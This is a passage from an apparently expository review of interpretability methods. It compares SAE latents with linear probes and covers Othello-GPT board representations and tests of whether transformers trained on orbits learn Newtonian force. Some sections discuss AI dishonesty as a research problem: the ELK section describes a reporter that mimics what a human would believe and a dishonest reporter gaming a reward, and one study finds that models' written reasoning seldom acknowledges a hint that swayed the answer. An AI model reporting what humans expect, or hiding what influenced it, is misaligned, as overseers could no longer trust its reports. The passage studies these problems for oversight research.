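Using all the normal examples, instead of only as many as there were rare ones, raised the AUC by about 0.05 on both tasks. This is an average over the five best probes, so it is evidence that probes can work with a handful of positive examples, but not that latents help.

One of their results does suggest an advantage for latents. When they had a language model write extra spam, the SAE probes kept improving even with 10 or 20 times as many examples. Probes that compared a new email with the average activation of each class got much worse. Many of the artificial emails were alike, which probably pulled the average away from real spam. Latents may be less sensitive to this, but tolerating poor extra data is a narrower benefit than needing fewer labels.

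### Where the prediction stands

Only the trial by Kantamneni and colleagues combined few labels, few latents and strong baselines, and there the prediction failed on average. It held on some individual datasets, but Smith and colleagues note that these tended to be simple ones for which the SAE had a single highly relevant latent. The prediction about unfamiliar inputs fared worse, since both studies that tested it against probes on raw activations found that those probes usually generalised better. The protein experiments found small gains and are worth repeating with stronger baselines, but they used a whole dictionary rather than a few latents. For now, a researcher with 20 labels should probably start with logistic regression on the raw activations.

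## Whose concept the labels describe

In DeepMind's experiment, a few SAE latents did worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful intent. The SAE may have missed one of the model's concepts, or the labels may describe a distinction that people make and the model makes slightly differently. The result started an argument about which of these had happened, and about whether the experiment tested the SAE's concepts at all.

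### Three readings of one failure

The DeepMind team had hoped that SAEs would represent concepts crisply and decompose activations completely, and they took their result as evidence against both. Marks replied that the experiment instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. If they don't, a few latents from even a perfect SAE might not beat a dense probe, which uses the whole activation.

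Marks also counts a linear probe as a baseline from outside interpretability, as long as researchers only use it to classify and never examine its direction. Losing to such a baseline would suggest that the task doesn't need interpretability. *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* gives a reason to expect this loss, since it argues that ordinary machine learning is hard to beat when a behaviour is easy to elicit and detect. Harmful prompts are also easy to collect and label. Marks would prefer a test like SHIFT, where a person reads the latents and decides which ones the classifier may use.

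Nanda answered that harmful intent is a task people care about, so it counts against SAEs if linear probes work and SAEs don't. Nanda would have accepted a slightly lower score, but took a large gap to mean that the SAE had not found the right concepts, "whether because harmful intent isn't a true concept, or because our SAEs suck". Nanda added that this experiment was one of several reasons for losing confidence in SAEs.

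Marks seems right about the logic. The prediction assumed both that the SAE had found the model's concepts and that a few of those concepts were enough for the task, so its failure doesn't show which assumption was wrong. Nanda's point about the gap is stronger against the idea that harmful intent has its own latent than against the SAE as a whole, since five latents were nearly enough on familiar prompts.

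A commenter objected that the experiment started with a human concept and looked for it in the model, whereas the appeal of SAEs is that they might find the concepts the model uses. Perhaps the SAE had learned what the commenter called "schmarmful intent", a concept that has a correlation of 0.98 with harmful intent as the benchmarks define it. A dense probe would match the benchmark better because it can combine anything in the activations to fit the labels, but someone who wants to predict the model's behaviour should study schmarmful intent. The commenter compared this to a general whose foreign recruits have a slightly different idea of honour, and who needs to understand that idea to predict what they will do.

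The suggestion is plausible, partly because the labels deliberately ignored the model's behaviour, so a harmful request kept its label even if a jailbreak got the model to comply. If the model's nearest concept were "request to refuse", it could match the labels on almost all ordinary prompts and still differ on successful jailbreaks, which the experiment included on purpose. But nobody has shown that this model has such a concept, and one could excuse any latent's failure by appealing to some unspecified similar concept. The commenter did propose testing the idea by predicting whether the model will refuse.

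### Ten examples rarely reveal a near neighbour

Suppose that the human concept and the model's concept disagree on a share $d$ of inputs. The probability that $n$ random examples include at least one disagreement is

$$1 - (1-d)^n .$$

If the two agree on 98% of inputs, ten examples expose the difference with a probability of only 18%. Reaching 95% takes 149 examples. (The commenter's figure was a correlation. For evenly balanced yes-or-no labels, a correlation of 0.98 means 99% agreement, which makes the difference even harder to find.)

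| Share of examples on which the concepts disagree | Chance that ten examples reveal it | Examples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 299 |
| 2% | 18% | 149 |
| 20% | 89% | 14 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 |

If two concepts agree on 98% of examples, about four in five sets of ten training examples would have the same labels under either concept. In those sets, the labels fit both concepts equally well, so the activations and the readout's biases determine which one the probe learns. When a set does include an example on which the concepts disagree, that example's label may look like a mistake.

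Even a large test set may not show whether a readout follows the model's concept or the human one. On 1,000 random prompts, a readout that followed the model's concept perfectly would get about 20 wrong and score 98%, and a slightly noisy readout of the human concept could get the same score. The errors are more informative than the score, since noise should scatter them, while a readout of a similar concept should make errors that have something in common. A readout that scores 98% may also be closer to the model's own concept than one that scores 99%.

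The last two rows of the table show why it is better to choose examples on which the concepts are likely to disagree. One way is to guess how the concepts might differ, as the DeepMind team did with harmful prompts that looked innocent and innocent prompts that looked harmful. Another is to run two readouts, such as a dense probe and a single latent, on unlabelled prompts and have people label only the prompts on which the readouts disagree. If the readouts disagree on 2% of 10,000 prompts, the researcher gets 200 informative examples without labelling the other 9,800. These examples over-represent difficult cases, so measuring overall accuracy still requires a random sample.

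Human labels on the chosen examples only show which readout follows the human concept. We need evidence from the model itself to tell which readout follows the model's concept.

### Black and white, mine and yours

In one well-studied case, researchers found out exactly how their labels differed from the model's concept. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model on 20 million games of the board game Othello. Each game was a series of random legal moves, written as a list of squares such as "E3", and the training data included neither the board nor the rules. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

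The model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. To check that it had not just memorised games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The best linear probe was wrong 20.4% of the time, not much better than the 26.7% for a linear probe on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong only 1.7% of the time, compared with 25.4% on the untrained network. They concluded that if the model represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

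They also used the nonlinear probe to edit the model's activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. The model's predictions then mostly matched the legal moves on the altered board. So the model used the information the probe had detected, which strengthened the case for a nonlinear representation.

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes finding a simpler explanation by looking at individual neurons. One neuron seemed to respond when square D1 was white and E2 was black, but only on odd-numbered moves. On even-numbered moves, it responded to the opposite colours. This makes sense if the model represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. Such a representation would suit the task because the model predicts moves for both players, and the rules are the same for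 each if we swap the colours.

The colour of a disc depends on both its owner and whose turn it is:

| Player to move | Owner of the disc | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Player to move | Black |
| Black | Opponent | White |
| White | Player to move | White |
| White | Opponent | Black |

Write $m = 1$ if the disc belongs to the player to move and $m = -1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Similarly, write $t = 1$ if it is black's turn and $t = -1$ if it is white's. The disc is black when $m \times t = 1$. A linear probe that can read $m$ and $t$ gives each case a score of the form

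$$\alpha m + \beta t + \gamma .$$

The scores of the two black cases sum to $2\gamma$, as do those of the two white cases, so no choice of weights can score both black cases above both white ones. A hidden layer can compute the colour from $m$ and $t$, and Nanda suspects the nonlinear probe did this.

The size of the linear probe's error fits this explanation. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the others would be right about 76% of the time. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports an accuracy of at most 75.0% for a linear probe with the original labels. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe on the same model reached 99.6%, slightly better than the 98.7% that the nonlinear probe reached with the original labels.

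Linear probes also did almost perfectly with the old labels when Nanda trained them on only odd or only even moves, because "black" and "mine" mean the same thing on black's turns. A probe trained on one player's turns also worked reasonably well on the other player's turns once Nanda reversed its output.

In Nanda and colleagues' experiment, the comparison between labels is more convincing than the control with an untrained network. That control was right at most 37% of the time, less often than a probe that called every square empty, so something other than the lack of training probably lowered its accuracy. But the intervention results are strong. Without an edit, the model's predictions differed from the legal moves on the altered board by 2.72 moves on average. Editing with the nonlinear probe reduced this to 0.12, and adding the linear probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" reduced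 it to 0.10.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) compares the two sets of labels on a separately trained model and also treats "my piece" and "your piece" as the more natural choice. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) uses a method that needs no labelled boards and reports up to 99% accuracy in identifying the right positions on the board.

None of these was a few-shot test. Nanda and colleagues' probes needed about 100,000 training samples, and more examples with the old labels would not have helped a linear probe. The mismatch would have been even harder to diagnose with only a few examples. If ten labelled positions all came from black's turns, a probe for "black" could classify every disc correctly in other positions from black's turns and still get nearly every disc wrong on white's.

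A researcher who keeps changing the labels after a probe fails may eventually find some that work by luck. That is very unlikely here, since the new labels followed from a pattern in the neurons and the new probe worked on 1,000 held-out games and in interventions. Nanda and colleagues also warn that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer. If a network that computes gravity had a neuron whose activation was the square of the distance between two objects, we could call it a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared.

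The model also represented which discs the latest move had flipped. The board labels covered only colours, so testing against them alone would have missed this. A linear probe detected the flipped discs with an F1 score of up to 97%. Subtracting the probe's direction for a flipped disc reduced the average number of wrong moves from 1.69 to 0.49, so this information seems to matter for the model's predictions.

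### What the model represents and what a person would say

The Othello researchers could distinguish the two concepts because anyone can label positions from white's turns. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a harder case, in which people can't correctly label the examples that would separate them.

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A *predictor* network takes a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and trick the camera into showing it still in place. To predict the video correctly, the predictor would need to represent the trick. They therefore want to train a *reporter*, an additional output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the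 room?"

People can label only the cases they understand. At least two reporters would fit those labels:

- The **direct translator** answers from what the predictor represents about the diamond.
- The **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from watching the video.

The direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers whenever people are right, so they have the same loss on correctly labelled training data. If people mislabel 1% of the examples, the human simulator can reproduce those mistakes and score 100%, while a perfect direct translator scores 99%. Held-out examples labelled by the same people would have the same bias. But if a plan fools the camera, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

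Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to get better data. Someone could secretly tamper with the vault and label the result, which would catch a reporter that simulates a naive observer but not one that simulates an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. AI assistants could teach people more about the world, but the predictor might learn some things from its training much more easily than people could through science. People could also adopt the model of the world that predicts best, but that model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond". The Alignment Research Center's first technical report describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

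Training that also favors some reporters over others doesn't obviously solve the problem either. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding answers that vary more with the predictor's internal state, since a direct translator has access to more than the video. A dishonest reporter could get this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a story that fits the video.

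These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any coherent situation, however unlikely, in which it fails. Their arguments therefore don't show that ordinary probes usually become human simulators. A linear probe is too simple to simulate a person's reasoning from scratch, but a language model learns from human writing and may already represent what people would say about a claim. The probe could then act as a human simulator by reading a single direction, and a researcher could not tell from eight human labels whether it had found that direction or one for what the model represents as true.

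Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in cases like this, where data that isolate the unwanted process are hard to collect. Another commenter doubted that such cases would arise in practice if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability. The commenter may be right about many current tasks, but more effort on data collection doesn't help if nobody knows the right answer.

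### Labels from the model's own behaviour

The proposal to predict refusals replaces the human label with something the model does. Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, use this idea to detect whether a misleading hint influenced a model's answer. They take multiple-choice questions and add a sentence such as "I think the answer is (D) but I'm curious to hear what you think." Then they compare the probability of the hinted answer with and without the hint:

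$$\Delta p = p_{\text{with hint}}(\text{hinted answer}) - p_{\text{without hint}}(\text{hinted answer}) .$$

If $\Delta p$ is more than 0.1, the label is "influenced". A linear probe trained on these labels, using the activation at the letter the model gives as its answer, can then detect influence without a second run. Across this task and two others, the probes classified 83–91% of held-out examples correctly.

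A human label for this task might record only that the prompt contains a hint, while the new label depends on the hint's effect. Hong and colleagues used the probe to check the models' written reasoning. In two of the three models, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 23–29% of the cases where the probe detected its influence.

But people still have to define the behaviour. With a threshold of 0.1, a rise in probability from 5% to 16% counts as influence even if the model's answer stays the same, while a rise from 45% to 54% doesn't count even if it changes the answer. Hong and colleagues are not entirely consistent about this, since elsewhere they describe the training label as whether the answer switched to the hinted one.

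The probe may also detect something that merely accompanies influence. It reads the activation at the answer letter, so it might just respond to the answer matching the hint. It might also respond to the model's uncertainty, because a model that doesn't know the answer is probably easier to sway.

Hong and colleagues tested a similar worry in another task, where a model writes out a long multiplication. They changed one of the intermediate results and labelled each example by whether the model's final sum followed the change. A probe that detected only whether the model knew the answer should give low scores when the model followed its written steps to a wrong answer. But these cases scored higher on average than correct answers that did not depend on the written steps (0.59 versus 0.34 in Qwen3-8B, and 0.60 versus 0.50 in Gemma 2 9B). This is good evidence against the simpler explanation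 in Qwen3-8B, but the difference in Gemma is small. Neither result rules out other cues in the task with hints.

A second behavioural measure may not be an independent check either. The probe for hints agreed on 93–96% of examples with a test of whether the hint had changed the answer, but Hong and colleagues point out that this only shows how well the probe reproduces its own training label. The probe's performance also depended on how the model answered. When Qwen3-8B wrote a long chain of reasoning first, the probe's F1 score, averaged over the two classes, fell from 0.92 to 0.78. Retraining the probe on such answers raised the score to 0.89.

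Predicting refusals would have similar limits. A model may represent a request as harmful and comply anyway, or refuse a harmless request because of one alarming word, so labels based on refusal may not match what the model represents as harmful. Successful jailbreaks can help separate the two, because a readout of refusal should stay low on them while a readout of harmfulness could still be high.

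## Whether the model may be changed by the test

Most of the tests so far keep the network fixed and fit a small readout to its activations. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead retrain the whole network on a small dataset and see how it generalises. They reason that a network that has learned how part of the world works should generalise accordingly, much as a physicist who knows Newton's laws needs only a few observations of a new planet. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) reply that retraining damages what it is supposed to measure.

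### The inductive-bias probe

Vafa and colleagues define a *world model* as a set of possible states and a rule that assigns each input to one of them. In Othello, an input is a list of moves and its state is the resulting board. A learner's *inductive bias* is its tendency to favour some rules over others when many fit the few labels it has been given. If a network has learned the world model, it should favour rules that depend only on the state.

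The test for yes-or-no labels works like this:

1. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Pick 100 inputs and give each one the label of its state.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on these examples and record its predictions for held-out inputs.
4. Repeat this with 100 random datasets.

A state that isn't in the dataset has no right answer, so the test doesn't measure accuracy. It measures how often two inputs get the same prediction. Write $\phi(x)$ for the state of input $x$, and $\hat m_D(x)$ for the prediction of the copy that was fine-tuned on dataset $D$. The two scores are

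$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big),$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big).$$

R-IB is high if the network treats inputs in the same state alike (it *respects* states), and D-IB is high if it treats inputs in different states differently (it *distinguishes* them).

Suppose a counter starts at position 1 on a line and can move right or stay. Two inputs end at position 2 and two end at position 3. There are four ways to label the two positions, which give four datasets, and each dataset includes labels only for the inputs "right" and "right, right". One learner predicts labels from the final position, while the other uses the number of moves and copies the label of the labelled input closest in length. The table shows their predictions for the four datasets in turn.

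| Input | Position | Learner that goes by position | Learner that goes by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| right, stay | 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| right, right | 3 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| right, stay, right | 3 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |

The real test scores only held-out inputs, but here we can score all four. The first learner always treats inputs at the same position alike, so its R-IB is 1. Its D-IB is 0.5 because the random labels of the two positions agree in half the datasets. The second learner's predictions for the two inputs at position 2 agree only half the time, while those for the two at position 3 always agree, so its R-IB is 0.75. Its D-IB is 0.25 because it always treats "right, stay" like the inputs at position 3.

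Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. Here the rescaled scores are 2 × R-IB − 1 and 2 × D-IB, and the second learner gets 0.5 on each. Neither score means much alone, because a learner that always predicted 0 would get 1 for respecting states and 0 for distinguishing them, and one that tossed a coin for every input would get the reverse.

### Positions on a line and Othello boards

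Vafa and colleagues tried the test on a line with five positions, which they call a lattice, and on Othello. They trained five kinds of network to predict the next move: two older recurrent networks (RNN and LSTM), a transformer (the design behind most language models), and the newer Mamba and Mamba-2. The networks' top predictions were legal moves at least 99% of the time. As a control, they fine-tuned untrained copies, with random weights, on the same datasets. Each cell below gives the untrained network's score, then the trained network's.

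| Design | Lattice, respects states | Lattice, distinguishes states | Othello, respects states | Othello, distinguishes states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35, 0.57 | 0.75, 0.80 | 0.23, 0.63 | 0.99, 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46, 0.78 | 0.72, 0.92 | 0.44, 0.56 | 0.68, 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27, 0.48 | 0.74, 0.68 | 0.71, 0.70 | 0.84, 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26, 0.57 | 0.77, 0.87 | 0.30, 0.68 | 0.93, 0.73 |
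| Mamba-2 | 0.24, 0.62 | 0.79, 0.86 | 0.47, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.69 |

The sum of the two scores minus 1 is a useful summary because it is 0 for both useless learners above and 1 for a perfect one. On the lattice, training raised this total for every design, from 0.17 to 0.70 for the LSTM but only from 0.01 to 0.16 for the transformer. In Othello, it rose from 0.22 to 0.43 for the RNN and fell from 0.55 to 0.33 for the transformer.

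By this measure, an untrained transformer generalised more in line with the board than one that had learned to play legal moves. This may be partly due to the test inputs, which were all openings made from the same ten moves in different orders, or shorter beginnings of those openings. A network could do fairly well on them by tracking only which moves had occurred, regardless of order.

The trained transformer was much better at learning natural facts about the board. After fine-tuning, it reached 95.6% accuracy at telling which colour had more discs, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one. Random labels are less natural to learn, because two boards that differ by a single disc get unrelated labels. If a network represents each square separately, as the probes in the previous section suggest, it can easily learn to count discs but will tend to give similar boards the same label. A low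 score for distinguishing states could therefore mean that the network generalises between similar boards, not that it lacks a representation of the board.

Vafa and colleagues argue that their scores predict how well a network learns such natural tasks. They combine the two scores into a ratio and report correlations of 0.48 to 0.96 with accuracy on three tasks, but omit the signs. Correlations calculated from their published scores have exactly these sizes but are negative, so networks with better ratios tended to be less accurate. Much of the negative correlation is due to one network, the untrained RNN, so the data do not establish that the test ranks networks backwards. They also do not support the claim that better scores go with better learning.

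If the networks don't generalise by board, they may generalise by which moves are legal, since legality is all they needed to learn in training. Different boards can have the same legal moves, so Vafa and colleagues tested this by splitting pairs of different boards into those with the same legal moves and those with different ones. The transformer's score for distinguishing states was 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. All five designs showed the same pattern in both domains. A network fine-tuned to output the whole board often got the board wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged.

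The second finding is probably the better evidence. Boards with the same legal moves are likely to be similar in other ways too, so a network that compared whole boards might show the same gap. On the lattice, for example, the three middle positions share the same legal moves, but they are also closer to each other than most pairs of positions are.

The scores also depend on the number of labelled examples. With 10 examples per dataset instead of 100, the transformer scored 0.86 for respecting Othello boards and 0.36 for distinguishing them. With 500, it scored 0.58 and 0.85. A single pair of scores therefore describes how a network generalises from a particular number of examples. With 10 examples, the scores mostly show that the network gives nearly every input the same answer.

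### Good orbits and bad forces

Kepler could predict the positions of planets accurately long before Newton explained their orbits. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned the laws that explain them. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets, recorded at regular intervals, in 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Its squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeated each planet's last position.

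They then applied a version of the inductive-bias probe for continuous quantities. Each of 100 datasets contained 100 examples of some linear function of a planet's true state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities). They compared the fine-tuned network with an *oracle*, a simple model given the true state as input. The network often made similar predictions for orbits with very different states, and different predictions for orbits with similar states.

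Next, they fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points on each orbit. It predicted the force poorly at the other points. An oracle that looked up the two most similar labelled states and combined their forces did well with the same labels.

In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the force in 9,000 simulated systems. They then used *symbolic regression*, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on five random samples of its predictions for other systems. The true force is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its star and $r$ is the distance between them. The search never found this law and returned a different formula for each sample, such as $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. When applied to the oracle's predictions, it recovered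 the right law every time.

This is good evidence that the fine-tuned network's predictions do not follow Newton's law. It is weaker evidence that the network behaves as if it had a separate law for each sample. The samples were drawn at random from one test set, and a search for a formula to fit bad predictions may return a different formula each time just because it is fitting errors.

The oracle also had the advantage of receiving the masses, while the network received only positions. Doubling the mass of a small planet doubles the force on it but leaves its orbit almost unchanged, so nobody could work out the force from the orbit alone. The network did receive the force at two points of each test system, but to benefit it would have had to memorise a correction for every system. The missing masses can't explain everything, though, because Vafa and colleagues found another false law when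 they used pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do reveal the masses. In the solar-system test, they also rescaled the forces within each orbit, so the planet's mass made no difference.

They also tried three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's position at 450 times, with numbers for 10 of the positions, and had to fill in the rest. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces. Most of the answers were poor, even though these models could presumably have stated Newton's law if asked. A model can thus fail to generalise from ten labels because it didn't recognise which part of its knowledge was relevant.

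These experiments all test a version of the claim that a label is easy to learn, with the whole network as the learner rather than a simple readout. A failure shows that fine-tuning did not lead the network to the right rule, but the right quantities may still have been present in its activations.

### The reply from frozen probes

Internò and colleagues looked for those quantities directly. They trained a transformer of the same size on orbits, froze its weights, and fitted a linear probe to predict the force on a planet at the next time step. They tested the probe on 50 sets of orbits outside the range of the training data and compared it with several alternatives.

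| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Small neural network on the same activations | 0.88 | 22.5% |
| Linear probe on the raw input | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Network with only its last layer fine-tuned | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Network with all its layers fine-tuned | 0.05 | 81.5% |

In our solar system, the frozen probe worked for most planets, though its correlation for Venus was only about 0.4. The fully fine-tuned network had a correlation of about −0.9 for Jupiter, as if the Sun were pushing the planet away. Fine-tuning mainly changed the deeper layers. Among the neurons it changed most, the best correlations with a planet's speed and distance fell by about 0.15, while those with mass stayed the same. Internò and colleagues conclude that the network had represented the physics and that fine-tuning overwrote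 this representation.

They also give an example in which fine-tuning made a network look better than it was. They trained four networks to predict the next step of simulated supernova explosions, and none predicted it well. Linear probes for the total internal energy of the gas failed too, with correlations of about 0.2 at best and an average error of 140% for the best-predicting network. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.71 and the average error 18%. The network had apparently learned something from the labels that it had not learned in its original training.

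This is a fair warning against using accuracy after fine-tuning to measure what a network had already learned. It applies less to the inductive-bias scores, which don't measure accuracy. Fine-tuning an untrained copy on the same labels would also have exposed the problem, and Vafa and colleagues included this control for the lattice and Othello.

The orbital result is harder to interpret because the methods received very different labels.

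| Test | What the labels trained | Number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Vafa and colleagues, lattice, Othello and orbital states | A fresh copy of the whole network for each dataset | 100 in each of 100 datasets |
| Vafa and colleagues, forces in the solar system | The whole network | 1% of the points on eight orbits, or about 80 |
| Vafa and colleagues, general law of force | The whole network | Forces from 9,000 systems, plus two points from each of 1,000 test systems |
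| Internò and colleagues, frozen network | A linear probe | 10,000 |
| Internò and colleagues, fine-tuned network | The whole network | A small dataset modelled on the original, with the same star mass throughout |

The frozen probe learned from 10,000 examples covering the same range as the network's original training data, while the fine-tuned network learned from a much narrower set. Internò and colleagues also fine-tuned with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) of 0.001, five times the rate Vafa and colleagues chose and twice the highest they tried. They chose the probe's layer by its results on the 50 test sets. Some of the gap between 0.91 and 0.05 may therefore be due to these differences. In a simulation of turbulent gas, under different conditions, the frozen probe and the fully fine-tuned network scored almost the same (0.83 and 0.81), so fine-tuning does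 not always do this kind of damage.

Talk of damage can also mislead, because every round of the inductive-bias probe starts from a fresh copy and leaves the original network intact. If a copy stops representing speed and distance as soon as it starts to learn about forces, that is a fact about how the network learns, which is what Vafa and colleagues set out to measure. The damage matters if someone takes the copy's failure as proof that the original network did not represent speed or distance.

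### Reading a force without knowing a law

A linear probe might be able to find the force in any network that predicts positions well, whether or not the network has learned anything about gravity. Let $r_t$ be a planet's position at time $t$, recorded at short intervals of length $\Delta t$. Its acceleration is approximately

$$a_t \approx \frac{r_{t+1} - 2r_t + r_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2},$$

which is a linear combination of three successive positions. Take a planet on a circle of radius 1 whose true acceleration is 1 towards the centre, with an interval of 0.2. Its horizontal positions just before, at and just after the rightmost point are 0.98007, 1 and 0.98007. The formula gives −0.997, which is almost exactly right.

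A network that predicts the next position has to represent that position somewhere, and it probably also represents the last two positions. If a linear probe can read all three, it can read the acceleration, and so the force on a planet of known mass. The same would be true of a ball on a spring or a car on a racetrack.

*When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) uses a thought experiment to show that a probe can compute acceleration correctly without identifying the force law. Suppose one force weakens with the square of the distance, like gravity, while another grows in proportion to distance, like the pull of a spring. With suitable units, an object at radius 1 can follow the same circle at the same speed under both. A probe that computes acceleration from positions would be right in both cases, so its accuracy would not show which law applied. Releasing the object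 from rest at radius 2 would distinguish the laws, because its acceleration there would be 1/4 under the first and 2 under the second.

Internò and colleagues' theory for their method supports this explanation. They derive an upper limit on a linear probe's error, and this limit is small whenever the network predicts well and the probed quantity is close to a linear function of the state. The derivation does not require the network to have learned a particular law.

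Their raw-input baseline seems to be only weak evidence against it. A linear probe on the input reached a correlation of just 0.45, but they describe this kind of baseline as a regression on the input at a single time, and nobody can compute an acceleration from one position. A fairer baseline would receive three successive positions, including the network's own prediction of the next one.

The explanation works only when the intervals between positions are short, but half of the sequences in the original training data had positions six months apart, long enough for Mercury to orbit the Sun twice. If the replication also used such sequences, three positions would not be enough to explain the probe's success on them.

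The same baseline has a clearer flaw in the turbulent-gas simulation. The internal energy there is 1.5 times the pressure summed over the whole picture, and pressure is one of the network's inputs, so a rule that gave pressure the same weight everywhere should come very close. The frozen probe used the same weights at every point, but the raw-input baseline seems to have had separate weights for each point and only nine simulations to learn them from. The baseline's correlation was 0.32. Symbolic regression then found that the energy predicted by the frozen probe was about 1.48 times the pressure, which may show little more than that the network had kept its input.

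In Newton's law the force also depends on mass, and there is little evidence of that dependence here. In the orbital experiment, the best formula from the frozen probe was $0.1/r^2$ plus a term built from sines, and neither mass appears in the inverse-square part. In the simplest candidate, $1/(1/r + 1.16)$, the force grows with distance. Even a perfect formula would not have settled whether the model contained the law, because symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from the oracle of Vafa and colleagues, which contained no law and only looked up similar states.

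The frozen probe therefore supports the claim that force can be decoded from the network with 10,000 labels. It does not show that a readout could learn force from a few examples, or that the network computes a force to predict where a planet will go.

### Tokens, context and Kepler's ellipses

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) accept that the original network had not learned Newtonian mechanics and look for the cause. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token with its own random starting embedding, so the network started with no information about which bins were close together in space.

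The released network never fully learned a map of space. Liu and colleagues fitted a linear function from its embeddings to the true coordinates, with an $R^2$ of about 0.86. When they used this function to plot a circular orbit, the orbit broke up into four blurred clouds. They argue that without a good map of space, a network can't compute the distance between two bodies, let alone the force. This may be too strong, because the network predicted positions almost perfectly, and deeper layers may hold a more accurate map than the embeddings do. But it is a plausible explanation for the poor force predictions, and it suggests that a failed test may reflect how researchers encoded the data.

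Using fewer bins improved the map. Using the coordinates as ordinary numbers also improved it, but small errors then built up quickly as the network predicted further ahead. Adding noise to the positions during training largely fixed this. Even so, a network given 100 past positions represented the properties of the planet's ellipse, such as its length and width, as in Kepler's description of orbits, and did not represent forces precisely. A network given only the last two positions represented forces precisely but not the properties of the ellipse. The table gives the $R^2$ of linear probes at the best layer.

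| Past positions available | Force | Properties of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues chose two positions because, in Newtonian mechanics, the last two positions are enough to determine the next one if the interval between them is short. The network that saw more past positions predicted more accurately, but its representation was not more Newtonian.

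The earlier argument about acceleration also applies here. Rearranging the formula gives $r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a_t\,\Delta t^2$. A network that accurately predicts $r_{t+1}$ from $r_t$ and $r_{t-1}$ must account for the remaining term, $a_t\,\Delta t^2$, so we should expect a linear probe to find the horizontal and vertical components of the force. A probe also found the force's magnitude, which is more informative because the magnitude is not a linear function of the positions.

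This is also the best case here for saying that a network uses the force, because predicting the third position from the first two requires the acceleration or something equivalent. But Liu and colleagues did not check this by intervening on the network. They also used the same star mass in every simulation, so the network could not learn how force depends on mass.

Liu argues in a blog post about the work, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, that a world model need not contain Newtonian physics, since people can predict the path of a ball without knowing any equations. This is a good reason not to conclude that a model has no world model just because it lacks the one being tested for. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can test only the world models that a researcher thinks of.

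### Tests that neither retrain nor merely read

Later work suggests that freezing the network is not enough to make a test trustworthy. One problem, familiar from language models, is that a probe can succeed even on an untrained network. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) reports that four of six networks with random weights passed a probe threshold that its authors had previously relied on. The orbital comparison by Internò and colleagues did not include an untrained network, so we don't know how much of the 0.91 came from training.

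A probe can also confirm that a model represents the current state correctly without testing how well the model predicts changes in that state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, simulated a cart that has to swing up and balance a pole, and added errors to the planning model's predictions of what happens next. Readouts of the state kept an $R^2$ of 1 while long-range predictions and task performance got worse. They therefore recommend having a model predict many steps ahead using only its own activations, and comparing the result with the activations it computes from real observations.

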